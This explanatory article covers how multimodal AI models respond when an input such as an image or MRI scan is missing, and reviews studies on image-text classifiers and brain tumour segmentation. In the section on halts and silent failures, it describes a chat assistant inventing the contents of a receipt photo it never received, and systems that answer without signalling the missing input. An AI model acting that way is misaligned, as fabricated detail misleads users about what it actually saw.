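# What AI models do when an input they were trained on is missing entirely

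## What it means for an input to be missing, and the four things that can follow

Many artificial intelligence (AI) models work from more than one kind of input. A hospital model may read a chest X-ray together with the referral note, and a driverless car may combine camera pictures with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The field that builds such models is called multimodal learning, and most of these models are designed to receive every input every time. But an upload can fail, a sensor can break, or nobody may have ordered the scan. The result depends on both the model and the ordinary software around it, and can be anything from a crash to a fluent description of a picture the model never received.

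### Modalities and a fixed set of inputs

A kind of input is called a *modality*, but researchers define the term differently. Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017), in *Multimodal Machine Learning*, define it as "the way in which something happens or is experienced", which amounts to classifying inputs by the human senses. The *Survey of Action Recognition, Spotting and Spatio-Temporal Localization in Soccer* (2023) also gives two competing definitions. Guo and colleagues (2019) define a modality by how a machine encodes information, so one text in two numerical encodings counts as two modalities. Parcalabescu and colleagues (2021) focus on the task, which they call multimodal when its inputs or outputs have different representations or consist of different basic units.

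A modality is one type of input with its own source, such as images, text, audio, LiDAR points or one kind of MRI scan. Defining modalities by source makes sense here because an input goes missing when its source fails. Four kinds of MRI scan of the same brain all look like grey pictures, so a definition based on the human senses would count them as one modality. Yet each needs its own run of the scanner, so any one of them can be missing while the other three are present.

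A model with M modalities is a function f(x1, ..., xM) with a fixed set of slots. In a model that screens social media posts, x1 might be the text, x2 the picture, and the output a label such as "hateful" or "harmless". In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) add the symbol ⊥ for "nothing arrived". Each slot may hold a real input or ⊥, so a post without its picture becomes (x1, ⊥). An *absent modality* is one that the model has a slot for but receives no data from at all in a given case.

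Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a set of examples. If every example is complete, ⊥ never appears in training, so no particular response to it is rewarded or penalised. Two models could fit the examples equally well and still behave completely differently when the image is missing. The number of combinations a model hasn't seen also grows quickly with the number of modalities. Text and image allow three combinations with at least one input present, three modalities allow seven, and four allow fifteen (2^M − 1 for M modalities). A model trained only on complete examples has seen only the combination in which every input is present.

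Such a model cannot compute an output for ⊥ itself, because ⊥ is not a picture, so someone has to supply a value in its place. Sui and colleagues list the usual choices: a masking token (a reserved symbol for "hidden"), a stream of zeros, or a learned vector that represents emptiness. Each of these, like a plain black image, is a *placeholder*, a value put where the absent input should be.

A toy example shows what a placeholder can do. Let t and v be numbers between 0 and 1 that summarise how suspicious the text and the picture of a post look, and let the model flag the post when

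2t + 3v − 4 > 0.

When both inputs are present, a suspicious text and a suspicious picture together are enough for the model to flag a post. If the picture is missing and the software fills in v = 0, the left side can never exceed −2, so the model passes every post, however vile the text, and no error appears. If the engineer instead fills in the average value, say v = 0.8, the model again flags posts with a very suspicious text (t above 0.8), which is more sensible. But 0.8 is also an ordinary value for a real picture, so nobody who looks at the inputs afterwards can tell that the picture was missing.

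The effect of a missing input also depends on how the empty slot enters the calculation. Many current models combine their inputs by attention, which scores each piece of input, turns the scores into weights and adds up the pieces in proportion to those weights. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the broadest survey of the subject, describes masks that make attention ignore a missing modality. The weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so masking a piece with a score of minus infinity gives it a weight of exactly zero. A vector of zeros fed in as if it were data typically scores 0, and because e^0 is 1, it still takes weight away from the inputs that are present.

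Some loss is unavoidable when an input goes, and judging a model fairly takes a yardstick for it. The usual one is a *single-input model*, trained only on the modality that remains. Sui and colleagues compare three arrangements for text and images: train and test on both, train and test on text alone, or train on both and test on text alone. With those three scores, the total drop splits into two parts:

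total drop = (full model with both inputs − single-input model) + (single-input model − full model without the image).

The first bracket is roughly how much the image helped. The second is how much worse the model does because it learned to rely on the image. When the second is positive, the simpler model would have been the better choice for these cases.

### Why inputs go missing

Wu and colleagues list faulty sensors, hardware limits, cost, privacy, interference from the surroundings and failed data transmission as reasons an input can be missing. Some of these are accidents and others are decisions. Clouds can hide the ground from an optical satellite while a companion radar can still image it. A wristband records no pulse when nobody is wearing it. A shopper may withhold personal data from a recommendation service, and a hospital may do without a scan that would be awkward to take during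 surgery.

When someone chooses to leave an input out, its absence can be informative in a way that an accidental loss is not. A doctor who orders no scan has often judged that the patient does not need one, so the missing scan can hint at the diagnosis. Research data seldom preserve such hints. Most public datasets are complete, as Wu and colleagues point out, and researchers who want to study missing inputs delete them themselves, often at random. Real failures are more structured, since devices drop out for long stretches, run out of battery or lose their connection. In severe cases, up to 90% of the samples in a dataset lack some input. Random deletion is therefore a simpler test than the conditions a model will meet in use.

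### Absent is not the same as degraded

A *degraded input* is noisy, blurred, partial or interrupted, but it still carries information. A blurred photograph of a street, for example, shows roughly where the cars are. Software can also judge from the signal itself how far to trust a degraded input, whereas an absent input provides no signal to judge. *Multimodal Learning Under Imperfect Data Conditions* (Liaqat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for making this judgment. Some give each input a confidence score and weight it accordingly, while others check whether one input agrees with the rest.

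Liaqat and colleagues observe that a corrupted input is harder to detect than a missing one because it looks present while it misleads. A missing input is one of the easiest faults in computing to detect when it occurs. The field is empty, the file has no bytes, or the request to the sensor times out. One line of ordinary code can test for that before the model runs, without machine learning.

The line between a degraded input and a missing one is not always clear. Wu and colleagues describe early work on recognising emotions from face and voice, in which blocked cameras and noisy microphones sometimes left researchers with samples that held only sound or only images. A preprocessing step that discards a bad recording turns a degraded input into a missing one. A missing input can also look present. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* describes how this happened on the small Mars helicopter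 Ingenuity, whose inclinometer stopped working during a winter of nights at about −80 °C. The inclinometer measured the direction of gravity before take-off so that the navigation software knew how the craft was tilted. After it failed, it kept sending packets of garbage, so a check that only tested whether data had arrived would have passed. The team found the fault in its preflight checks of the sensors.

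NASA then used *imputation*, which means estimating a missing input from the inputs that are present. A software patch intercepted the garbage and replaced it with packets computed from another instrument, the inertial measurement unit, which has its own accelerometers. The estimates were somewhat less accurate, but the navigation algorithms processed them just as they had the original readings. This was harmless because the engineers had written the patch themselves and knew the readings were estimates. In a hospital or a web service, the person who reads the answer may be several steps removed from the person who chose the placeholder, and may not know that one was used.

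The same problem occurs in ordinary database tables. *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data* (Hua and Pei, 2007) distinguishes missing values marked with a symbol outside the range of legal values from disguised ones, which are recorded as a legal value. A web form with "male" preselected can record people as male who never stated their sex, and a compulsory date of birth field leads to many people being recorded as born on 1 January. Anyone with medical knowledge can tell that a blood pressure of 0 is not a real reading, but that knowledge doesn't help them spot an extra "male". Hua and Pei found disguised missing values in a well-known diabetes dataset that many earlier machine learning studies had presumed complete.

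One way to find values that disguise missing data relies on people and systems reusing the same few placeholders. By that reasoning, an auditor can detect a constant placeholder, such as all zeros, because no camera produces the identical black frame ten thousand times. A good imputation is much harder to detect because it differs from case to case and looks like real data. The safe course is to store a separate marker beside the filled-in value to show that the original was missing. If that marker is lost, the better the imputation, the harder it is for an auditor to tell that the input was missing.

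An imputed picture does not restore the lost information, even if it looks convincing. It is a function of the text (plus, perhaps, some random noise), so it adds no information about the case beyond what the text already provides. It can still help, because it puts the input into a form the model has learned to use, and because the imputing network has learned from its own training how pictures and texts usually go together. But it cannot supply the details of the missing picture that differed from what the text would suggest. Wu and colleagues make a related point when they distinguish modalities whose content overlaps with the others from those that hold something unique, and they warn that generated inputs often contain artefacts or hallucinations.

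### Halt, silent failure, invented input, alert

A second-hand marketplace's app might suggest a price from a photograph and a short description. If a seller's photo fails to upload and the pricing model requires both inputs, the program throws an error and the seller sees "Something went wrong". This is a *halt*, meaning that the software stops and returns no answer.

An engineer who is tired of such complaints may have the app fill the slot with a black image. The next seller whose upload fails describes a "solid oak table, good condition", and the app suggests 240 euros with the same apparent confidence as usual. The photograph showed a deep scratch across the top, but the app didn't factor it into the price. This is a *silent failure*, an answer without any sign that a needed input was missing. The two outcomes are close, since a small, well-meant repair turned one into the other.

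Models that write text can go further and *invent the input*. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant to add up the receipt in an attached photo, but the attachment never went through, and the assistant lists a coffee, two sandwiches and a total of 17.40. *Mirage* is a recent name for a confident answer that describes or relies on an image the model was not given. An invented input does more harm than a bare wrong number in one respect, because the made-up detail looks like proof that the photo arrived.

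A bank's app that opens accounts may instead respond, "We have your form, but no photo of your passport. We need it to check your name and date of birth." This is an *alert*, a message reporting that an input is missing and, at best, which input it is and why the system needs it.

A halt is different from an alert, though the two are sometimes confused because both break the routine. The seller who reads "Something went wrong" does not know whether the photo, the network or the whole service is at fault, and will probably press the same button again. The program's log may record an exact error about the dimensions of an array, but that helps only a developer. An alert need not stop anything. The marketplace could show 240 euros with a note that the estimate is based only on the description and that a photo would take scratches and wear into account. Whether the system answers and whether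 it reports the missing input are separate design decisions, and a halt settles only the first.

Halting keeps anyone from acting on a wrong answer, but how useful that is depends on what happens in the meantime. A web form can wait until tomorrow, whereas a car that loses a sensor at motorway speed has to do something within a second.

### Families of remedy

Engineers can respond to a missing input in five broad ways. A *placeholder* fills the slot with a fixed or learned value and keeps the software running. *Imputation* fills it with an estimate, perhaps copied from a similar case or generated by a neural network. *Modality dropout* removes whole modalities at random during training, so that the model learns to work without them and to respond to ⊥. *Abstention* is declining to answer. *Acquisition* is obtaining the missing input after the model or its operator has asked for it.

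Research has concentrated mostly on keeping models answering when an input is missing. Wu and colleagues, whose survey now covers papers up to August 2025, sort the methods into two groups. "Data processing" methods fill the gap, either in the raw input (with zeros or generated images, for example) or in the model's internal representation of it. "Strategy design" methods change the model so that it accepts any subset of inputs, or choose among several models according to which inputs are available. Of the 315 papers analysed, 75.5% try to recover the missing information and the rest work without recovering it. The stated goal is performance close to that of a system with complete data. The survey's finer scheme has twelve categories, but none for abstaining, acquiring the missing input or telling the user. Liaqat and colleagues list the same gap as an open problem, noting that most of these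 models give no insight into why they ignored, compensated for or hallucinated a modality.

One reason may be that abstention is awkward to score. A system that declines every request never fails silently but is useless, so a fair test must also count *false abstention*, which is declining when the needed input is present and valid. Acquisition has more tangible drawbacks, such as another hour in the scanner or a customer who gives up halfway through the form, but it is the only one of the five that brings in new information about the case.

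## Image-and-text classifiers tested without the image

A classifier trained on posts with both text and pictures usually does worse when given only the text than a text-only classifier does, even though it was trained on the same text. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen.

### A worked example

Let a and b be numbers between 0 and 1 that summarise the text and the picture of a post, each usually close to the correct label (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless). A model trained on both might learn

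score = 0.5a + 0.5b

and flag the post when the score is above 0.5. The equal split is a good choice while both inputs arrive. If a and b err independently and by similar amounts, their average has half the variance of either one.

Suppose the picture does not arrive and the software sets b to 0. A hateful post with a = 0.9 then scores 0.45, and the model misses it. A text-only model that uses a as its score gives the same post 0.9. The two-input model gives the text only half the weight because the picture supplied the other half in training. As in the earlier toy example, no post without its picture can score above the two-input model's threshold, since a cannot exceed 1.

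In this model, a zero for b means that the picture looks entirely harmless, not that it is missing. Filling b with its average from the training data works better. If half the posts are hateful, that average is 0.5, so the post scores 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 and the model catches it. With b filled this way, the model makes the same decisions as the single-input model, since 0.5a + 0.25 is above 0.5 exactly when a is above 0.5.

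That success depends on the share of hateful posts in the data. Suppose only one post in ten is hateful, and b is about 0.9 for hateful posts and 0.1 for harmless ones. The average of b is then 0.18, so a hateful post with a = 0.8 scores 0.49 and is classified as harmless.

In real networks, the effect of the zeros also depends on where they go in. Image software commonly subtracts the average colour of the training pictures from a photo before the network receives it. Zeros inserted before that step make a black picture, while zeros inserted after it make a flat picture of the average colour.

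### Early evidence from film posters and food photos

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) describe *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* as the first study of this problem in transformers, the attention-based networks behind most current models. They tested ViLT, a transformer that processes words and image patches together, on three datasets. For MM-IMDb, the model predicts a film's genres from its poster and plot summary. For UPMC Food-101, it identifies which of 101 dishes a photo and its accompanying text show, and for Hateful Memes, it classifies memes as hateful or not. They trained ViLT on complete image-text pairs, then tested it with every image but the text for only 30% of cases.

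When ViLT had the text for almost a third of the films, its F1 score fell from 55.3 to 31.2, below the 35.0 of a ViLT trained on posters alone. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses.) On the dishes, the same loss of text reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 65.9%, below the 71.5% of a model trained on photos alone. On Hateful Memes, ViLT still scored higher than a model trained on pictures alone, with an AUROC of 60.2 against 56.3. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one.

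These averages combine cases with and without text, so accuracy without text is lower than they show. For the dishes, it can be estimated because overall accuracy is a plain average. If ViLT keeps its 91.9% accuracy where text is present, it must be right about 55% of the time where it is missing to reach 65.9% overall. A second test, with text for 10% of the cases, gave 58.4% overall, which implies the same 55%. That is about 17 points below the model trained on photos alone.

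When Ma and colleagues removed one input from every case, ViLT never scored higher than a model trained only on the remaining input. On Hateful Memes, it scored 54.9 without text, against 56.3 for the picture-only model, and 55.7 without pictures, against 58.3 for the text-only model. On the film dataset, it scored 47.4 without posters, against 52.5 for the text-only model. The paper gives a score of 35.0 for films with no text, well above the 23.1 it gives with 10% of the text left. The model trained on posters alone also scored 35.0, so the paper may have repeated that number by mistake.

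Shared weights are one cause of such losses, but the model may also never have been properly trained on the weaker input. *UniMod* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in medical diagnosis, where a doctor's note may contain the words "suspected glaucoma" while the photograph of the eye shows only subtle changes. With the usual loss function for yes-or-no questions, training adjusts the weight on an image feature b in proportion to (p − y)b, where p is the predicted probability and y the true label. If the note alone brings p to 0.98 for a sick patient, the remaining error is 0.02, and the image weight gets one twenty-fifth of the adjustment it would have got at p = 0.5. The image weight therefore stays undertrained, and this goes unnoticed as long as the notes are available.

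Gu and colleagues counter this by training the model to make the diagnosis from each input separately as well as from both. Their results also show that the image may add little when a note is present. On the glaucoma data, the text-only prediction reaches an AUROC of 0.855 (on a scale from 0 to 1), about the same as the joint prediction. The better-trained image branch is mainly useful for patients who have no note.

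Ma and colleagues also compared early fusion, where text and image interact from the network's first layer, with late fusion, where they interact only at the last. With 30% of the text left, late fusion did better on the dishes (69.1% against 65.9%) and early fusion did better on the memes (60.2 against 57.8). Results on the films were nearly equal (31.2 for early fusion, 31.0 for late). The best fusion therefore depends on the dataset. Hateful Memes includes examples designed to defeat models that rely on the words or the picture alone, so a model needs enough layers to relate the two. For films, the plot summary is often enough to identify the genre without the poster.

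### The same test in 27 settings

Sui and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with the image absent from every test case. They trained nine models on each of three datasets, 27 settings in all. Six of the models combine a text encoder with an image encoder. They do this by placing the two outputs side by side (concatenation), by using a learned gate that controls how much of each output passes, or by cross-attention, in which each input takes in a weighted mixture of the other. Two more models process text and image separately until near the end. The ninth is BLIP-2, a vision-language model, with a classifier on top.

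The datasets were Hateful Memes, IU-XRay (chest X-rays with their reports) and SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether a photo supports or contradicts a sentence. The table shows average F1 over three runs for six of the 27 settings, with a column for each of the three training and testing regimes.

| Model and dataset | Train and test on both | Train and test on text | Train on both, test on text |
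|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 |
| Gate, SNLI-VE | 86.53 | 82.31 | 71.70 |
| BLIP-2, SNLI-VE | 81.72 | 77.51 | 70.64 |
| Cross-attention, Hateful Memes | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 |
| Cross-attention, IU-XRay | 84.57 | 80.97 | 80.00 |
| Cross-attention with larger encoders, Hateful Memes | 66.93 | 66.93 | 66.85 |

The scores fall from left to right in 26 of the 27 settings, including those in the first five rows. In the remaining setting, shown in the last row, the first two regimes tie. The text-only model beat the two-input model tested without its image in all 27.

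Removing the image lowered F1 by 4.74 points on average, with drops ranging from 0.08 to 20.29. Based on the full set of published scores, about 1.4 points of the average drop came from losing the image's information, and the other 3.3 were the model's disadvantage against the text-only model. On average, about 70% of the loss therefore came from how the model had trained rather than from the missing information.

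The effect varies widely. The gap with the text-only model averages 6.9 points on SNLI-VE, but it is below 1.4 in 14 of the 27 settings, and some of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Scores on Hateful Memes had little room to fall. The nine models scored between 66.93 and 69.46 with both inputs, and a program that flags every meme scores about 67 on an evenly split test, because it finds all the hateful ones and half its flags are right.

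Models with cross-attention tended to lose more, which makes sense if mixing the inputs causes the damage. But the smallest drop, 0.08 points, also occurred in a cross-attention model.

A text-only model can score 82 on SNLI-VE, which asks about photos, because the wording of the sentences partly reveals the answer. This is a known flaw of the dataset. Sui and colleagues added controls for it and found the same ordering on data without the flaw. The flaw still affects how to interpret the text-only score, since a correct answer based on wording alone is a guess about a photo the model never received.

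Results on A-OKVQA, one of the additional datasets, support the point that a placeholder is a value. The dataset has multiple-choice questions about pictures. The model trained on both inputs answered 50.79% correctly with the right picture, 38.94% with the placeholder, and 39.85% when the researchers shuffled the pictures so that questions came with the wrong ones. The placeholder lowered accuracy about as much as a wrong picture did. A text-only model answered 47.17% correctly.

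Some results point the other way. *Towards Stable Cross-Domain Depression Recognition under Missing Modalities* (2025) describes a model trained once on complete text, audio and video from several datasets. When inputs were missing, it matched or beat versions trained on a single dataset. It had learned from more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on several inputs, but it suggests that broader training can outweigh the disadvantage.

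### What the geometry shows

To find out what differs inside the models, Sui and colleagues compared each one with a text-only twin of the same design. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of weights, W, and a standard decomposition rewrites any such table as

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V and U are the singular vectors, which are directions in the input and output respectively, and the numbers in Σ are strengths. The layer projects its input onto each column of V, multiplies the result by the corresponding strength, and outputs it along the matching column of U. The layer responds most to the part of its input that lies along the few columns of V with the greatest strengths.

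Principal angles measure how far apart two such sets of directions are, from 0° (identical) to 90° (perpendicular). In the worked example, W is the single row (0.5, 0.5), so it has one input direction, halfway between the text and picture axes, with a strength of 0.71. The single-input model's row is (1, 0), which lies on the text axis, so the angle between the two directions is 45°.

In the real models, the layers where text and image interact had often turned substantially. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, one such layer was on average 16° from its twin, while the final classifying layer was only 2° away. Across the 27 settings, after rescaling within each model family, the angle in the interaction layers correlated with the total drop at r = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

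The correlation does not prove that the turning causes the drop. The total drop includes the loss of the image's useful information, so a task in which images help a lot could produce both large angles and large drops even if learned dependence did no damage. The 27 points also come from only three datasets. The drops are largest on SNLI-VE, whose models had more opportunity to drift from their twins because it has 353,482 training examples, compared with 8,500 for Hateful Memes and 2,928 for IU-XRay. A large angle is not always harmful. In the concatenation model trained on SNLI-VE, the layer that carries only image data had turned by 19°, but it did not contribute to the errors because its output without an image was the same for every case.

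Part of the text-only twin's lead may also come simply from familiarity with the placeholder. The twin had the placeholder in its image slot throughout training, while the two-input model first received it during the test.

### Geodesic Unlearning

Sui and colleagues change the angle and measure how the score responds, which is a stronger test than a correlation. They change it with a repair they call Geodesic Unlearning. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface, and unlearning here means weakening a learned dependence without retraining the whole model.

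To repair the model, the researchers first train the text-only twin, which must have the same layer shapes. To choose which layer to change, they measure each candidate's angle to the twin and how far the model's internal representation lies on the wrong side for cases it gets wrong, compared with cases it gets right. They put both measures on a common scale, add them, and choose the layer with the highest sum. They then rotate that layer's eight strongest input directions three quarters of the way towards the twin's, shrinking every principal angle by the same fraction. Finally, they rebuild the layer with the rotated directions, keeping its old strengths and output directions and everything outside the top eight. The rest of the model is unchanged, and the twin is no longer needed.

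In the worked example, three quarters of 45° is 33.75°, and the weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.69, 0.14). The hateful post without a picture now scores 0.62 instead of 0.45, so the model catches it. But a post with ambiguous text (a = 0.5) and a damning picture (b = 0.9) falls from 0.70 to 0.47, so the model now misses it.

On the cross-attention models, the edit raised the score without images from 66.35 to 74.41 on SNLI-VE, from 57.63 to 60.88 on Hateful Memes and from 80.00 to 81.41 on IU-XRay. With both inputs present, the models lost 0.1 points on SNLI-VE and IU-XRay and 1.3 on Hateful Memes. The gain depends heavily on the model's design. On SNLI-VE, the two models that combine text and image only at a late stage gained 1.2 points on average, and BLIP-2 gained 0.01. Sui and colleagues suggest that the dependence in such models is spread over many layers, so editing one layer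 cannot correct it.

The need for a text-only twin weakens the practical case for the edit, because an operator who has trained one could send it every input that arrives without an image. The twin scores 81.85 on SNLI-VE, compared with 74.41 for the repaired model, though the repaired model is 0.4 points ahead on IU-XRay. Apart from that gain, the main advantage of the edit is that the operator needs to keep only one model in service.

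The geometric explanation also leaves one result unexplained. As a control, Sui and colleagues moved the same eight directions towards the same twin in a straight line instead of along the geodesic, and scored only 66.84 on SNLI-VE. But by their formula, the two routes barely differ. Three quarters of the way along, they are 0.02° apart for directions that started 16° apart, and about 4° apart for directions that started at right angles. It is hard to see how such small angles produce a difference of more than seven points, so the result needs independent replication.

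### Showing the model incomplete cases

A more direct remedy is to include cases without images in training. Sui and colleagues retrained the cross-attention model with two losses, one for complete cases and one, at half the weight, for the same cases without their image. Its SNLI-VE score without images rose from 66.35 to 79.92, close to the twin's 81.85, while its score with both inputs fell by 0.9 points. The geometric edit had left BLIP-2 almost unchanged, but retraining raised its score from 70.64 to 75.05. Retraining the cross-attention model took about 43 minutes, compared with 36 for training the twin and making the edit. These results fit the familiarity explanation well but do not rule out the geometric one, because retraining also changes the layers.

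Ma and colleagues had found much the same in 2022. They trained ViLT on three tasks at once, with image only, text only and both, and used masks to keep each single-input task from drawing on the other input. With 10% of the text left, the film score was 37.3 with the masks and 23.0 without them, compared with 35.0 for the poster-only model. They also built an automatic search for the best fusion layer, but without the three-task training, the search lowered the film score from 31.2 to 28.6 when 30% of the text was left. They say their method can ensure only that the model does no worse than a single-input one, which may not be enough for a driverless car.

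Reza, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens*, combine practice on incomplete cases with a learned stand-in. Transformers often gather an input into a single summary vector, known as the class token. The researchers add one more vector to each encoder, the proxy token, and train it to resemble the *other* input's class token. The image encoder thus produces both a summary of the photo and an estimate of what the summary of the text would have been. When both inputs arrive, the model adds the two real summaries. When the text is missing, a switch puts the image encoder's proxy in its place. The training loss is

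total loss = task loss + 0.2 × alignment loss,

where the alignment loss is the squared difference between each proxy and the summary it imitates. The pretrained encoders stay fixed apart from small add-on adjustments, so for the image-and-text models training changes only about 0.27 million of 196 million parameters.

When text was missing from every Food-101 case, the model with proxy tokens identified 75.66% of the dishes. FiLM, an older way of combining inputs, identified 4.68%, not far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing. This comparison overstates the benefit of proxy tokens because the methods do not all use the same encoders. In a comparison on equal terms, Reza and colleagues found that the model with proxy tokens scored 25.59 points higher than a standard model (about 50%) and 11.96 points higher than one trained with modality dropout (about 64%). When the image was missing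 instead, the gain over the standard model was only 5.07 points, because most dishes can be identified from text alone.

Most of the gain over modality dropout appears to come from having an extra trainable summary of the photo, and only a small part from imitating the missing summary. When the researchers set the weight of the alignment loss to zero, the model still reached 73.12% without text. This fits the general limit on imputation, since the proxy depends on the photo alone.

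The proxy corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of the test cases without text and contributed to a wrong answer in about 3%. In one of those errors, the proxy's attention focused on the melted cheese of a French onion soup, and the model called it shrimp and grits. The switch must detect that the text is missing before adding the proxy, so the system already has the information needed for an alert. The method uses this information only to choose which vector to add, and outputs a dish name with no sign that the text was missing.

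## Brain tumour segmentation without one of the four MRI scans

Surgeons and radiotherapists who treat a brain tumour need its outline in three dimensions. Drawing the outline by hand is slow, and two experts rarely draw the same one, so researchers train networks to do it. In this task, called segmentation, the network labels every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) as healthy tissue or as a particular part of the tumour. Most of these networks take four MRI scans of each patient as input, but hospitals often have fewer.

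### What each scan shows

All four scans come from the same machine with different settings. *Modality redundancy for MRI-based glioblastoma segmentation* (De Sutter, Wuts et al., 2024) explains what each contributes. A T1 scan shows the anatomy of the brain. Contrast-enhanced T1 (T1CE) repeats that scan after an injection, typically of gadolinium, which brightens areas where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, often where the tumour is dense. T2 is sensitive to water, so it shows both the swelling around a tumour (oedema) and the fluid that normally surrounds the brain. FLAIR resembles T2 but suppresses the signal from that fluid, so the swelling is easier to distinguish.

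Researchers usually score three nested regions. The *enhancing tumour* is the part that lights up with contrast, the *tumour core* adds the dead tissue inside it, and the *whole tumour* adds the oedema. The usual score is the Dice coefficient. If P is the set of voxels the network marks and G the set the expert marks,

Dice = 100 × 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|),

which runs from 0 for no overlap to 100 for identical outlines. A network that marks exactly half of a tumour and nothing outside it scores 67.

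Most of the training data comes from the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS), in which every patient has all four scans. Hospital archives are often less complete. De Sutter and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 220 European institutions, in which 98.3% routinely acquired T1CE in three dimensions, but only 31.1% did so for FLAIR, 9.4% for T1 and 3.9% for T2. Almost all acquired two-dimensional versions of each scan, but developers train mostly on three-dimensional ones. In *Robust Deep Learning–based Segmentation of Glioblastoma on Routine Clinical MRI Scans* (Eijgelaar, Visser and colleagues, 2020), 54% of the 634 patients from six hospitals lacked at least one of T1, T2 and FLAIR.

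### From a halt to a silent failure

At each voxel, the first layer of a typical network computes

output = w₁·T1 + w₂·T1CE + w₃·T2 + w₄·FLAIR + constant,

where each w is a small block of weights applied to that voxel and its neighbours in one scan. If the layer does this with 32 different sets of weights, each covering a block of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, its weights form an array of 32 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 numbers. The 4 is fixed when the engineer builds the network. If the software loads only three scans, there is nothing to multiply by the fourth block, and the program stops with an error about the shape of the array. *TARDis* (2025), which proposes a tumour network for a variable number of scans, has to work around a similar restriction, because standard software typically needs every case in a training batch to have the same dimensions.

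Such an error can show that the input had three channels instead of four, but not necessarily which scan is missing. The network identifies scans only by their position in the stack. If T2 is missing, FLAIR moves into third place, and the array has the same shape as if FLAIR were missing.

Replacing the missing scan with zeros takes one line of code and removes the error, but as with the image-and-text classifiers, zero is a meaningful value. Preprocessing commonly sets each scan's average brightness to 0, so an all-zero scan has average brightness everywhere, as Eijgelaar and colleagues note. Oedema is bright on FLAIR, so an all-zero FLAIR scan resembles one of a brain with no oedema.

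Researchers trained a network on 93 complete public cases to outline the tumour core. It reached a median Dice of 81 on other public cases, 65 on hospital patients with all four scans, and 9.5 on hospital patients with a scan missing. The last two figures also reflect differences between hospitals, because the missing scans were concentrated in two of the six. To isolate the effect of missing scans, the researchers took 20 patients with complete scans from a single hospital and replaced scans with zeros. The median Dice was 53 with all four scans, 30 without T2 and 13 without FLAIR.

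Removing T1 as well as FLAIR then raised the median score from 13 to 41. Removing a second scan cannot add information about the tumour, so lost information alone does not explain the low score without FLAIR. Training had presumably tuned the weights on T1 to work together with FLAIR, so they made the output worse once FLAIR was constant. The individual numbers are rough because they come from twenty patients, but the other hospitals showed the same trend.

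In all these cases, the model outputs an ordinary tumour outline. A surgeon who compares it with the scans may notice that it misses most of the tumour, but nobody checks the outlines in a research pipeline that only records the volumes of a thousand tumours.

### Modality dropout, step by step

Modality dropout gives the network practice with missing scans. Shen and Gao (2019), in *Brain Tumor Segmentation on MRI with Missing Modalities*, were early users of the idea for this task, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric Latent Diffusion for Brain Tumour Segmentation with Missing Modalities*, set out a particularly clear version. For every training example, the program does the following:

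1. It draws a list of four ones and zeros at random, such as (1, 0, 1, 1), from the 15 lists that contain at least one 1.
2. It multiplies each scan by its entry in the list, so that a dropped scan becomes all zeros.
3. It runs the network on the result.
4. It compares the output with the expert's complete outline and adjusts the weights.

The next time the same patient comes up, the program draws a new list. (Nguyen and colleagues generate outlines by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, so their loss compares noise rather than outlines. The target is still derived from the expert's complete outline.)

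The fourth step matters most because the loss penalises the network for leaving out any of the oedema, even when FLAIR is missing. The network therefore has to find signs of oedema in T2. When the remaining scans show no sign of some part of the tumour, the loss still penalises leaving that part out, and the best the network can do is predict what is typical. The loss does not reward the network for reporting that a scan was missing.

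Researchers differ widely in how often they drop scans during training. If they draw uniformly from the 15 possible combinations of available scans, each scan is missing 47% of the time, and the network sees a complete case only once in 15 examples. Eijgelaar and colleagues dropped T1, T2 and FLAIR independently, each with a probability of 20%, which leaves 51% of originally complete cases intact. They never dropped T1CE, so this procedure did not train their network to handle cases where that scan is missing.

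Eijgelaar and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from dropout when all four scans were present, even though one set of weights has to serve many combinations of scans and sees fewer complete cases. Their dropout network scored 77 and the standard one 53, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also trained networks on hospital data from five or six centres, with zeros in place of the scans patients were actually missing. Adding dropout to these networks made no significant difference, probably because the data already contained enough incomplete cases to learn from.

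When a missing scan is only replaced with zeros, the network has to infer from those zeros that the scan is missing. *LASSNet* (2026) also gives the network the list of ones and zeros as an input, so it can distinguish a missing scan from one that contains zeros.

### Glioblastoma with and without FLAIR

*A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR* (Öchsner, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of dropout for segmenting glioblastoma, the most common malignant tumour that starts in the adult brain. The researchers trained nnU-Net, a standard segmentation system that configures itself for each dataset, on 848 BraTS patients and tested it on 403 University of Pennsylvania patients who were not in the training data. In the dropout version, they replaced FLAIR with zeros in 35% of training samples and left the other three scans unchanged. For comparison,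 they trained a separate network on T1, T1CE and T2 only.

| Network and scans at test time | Whole tumour | Tumour core | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all four scans | 95.5 | 96.5 | 94.1 |
| Dropout, all four scans | 95.6 | 96.4 | 94.0 |
| Standard, FLAIR set to zero | 60.4 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| Dropout, FLAIR set to zero | 92.6 | 96.2 | 93.5 |
| Trained and tested on three scans | 93.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 |

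The numbers are median Dice scores. Without FLAIR, the standard network still outlines the core and the enhancing part well, but it misses much of the oedema. A network that marked 43% of the tumour and nothing outside it would score a Dice of 60.4. On average, the standard network underestimated the volume of the whole tumour by 45.6 millilitres. The dropout network's average error was 0.8 millilitres, although its errors for individual patients typically ranged from about 21 millilitres too low to 22 too high.

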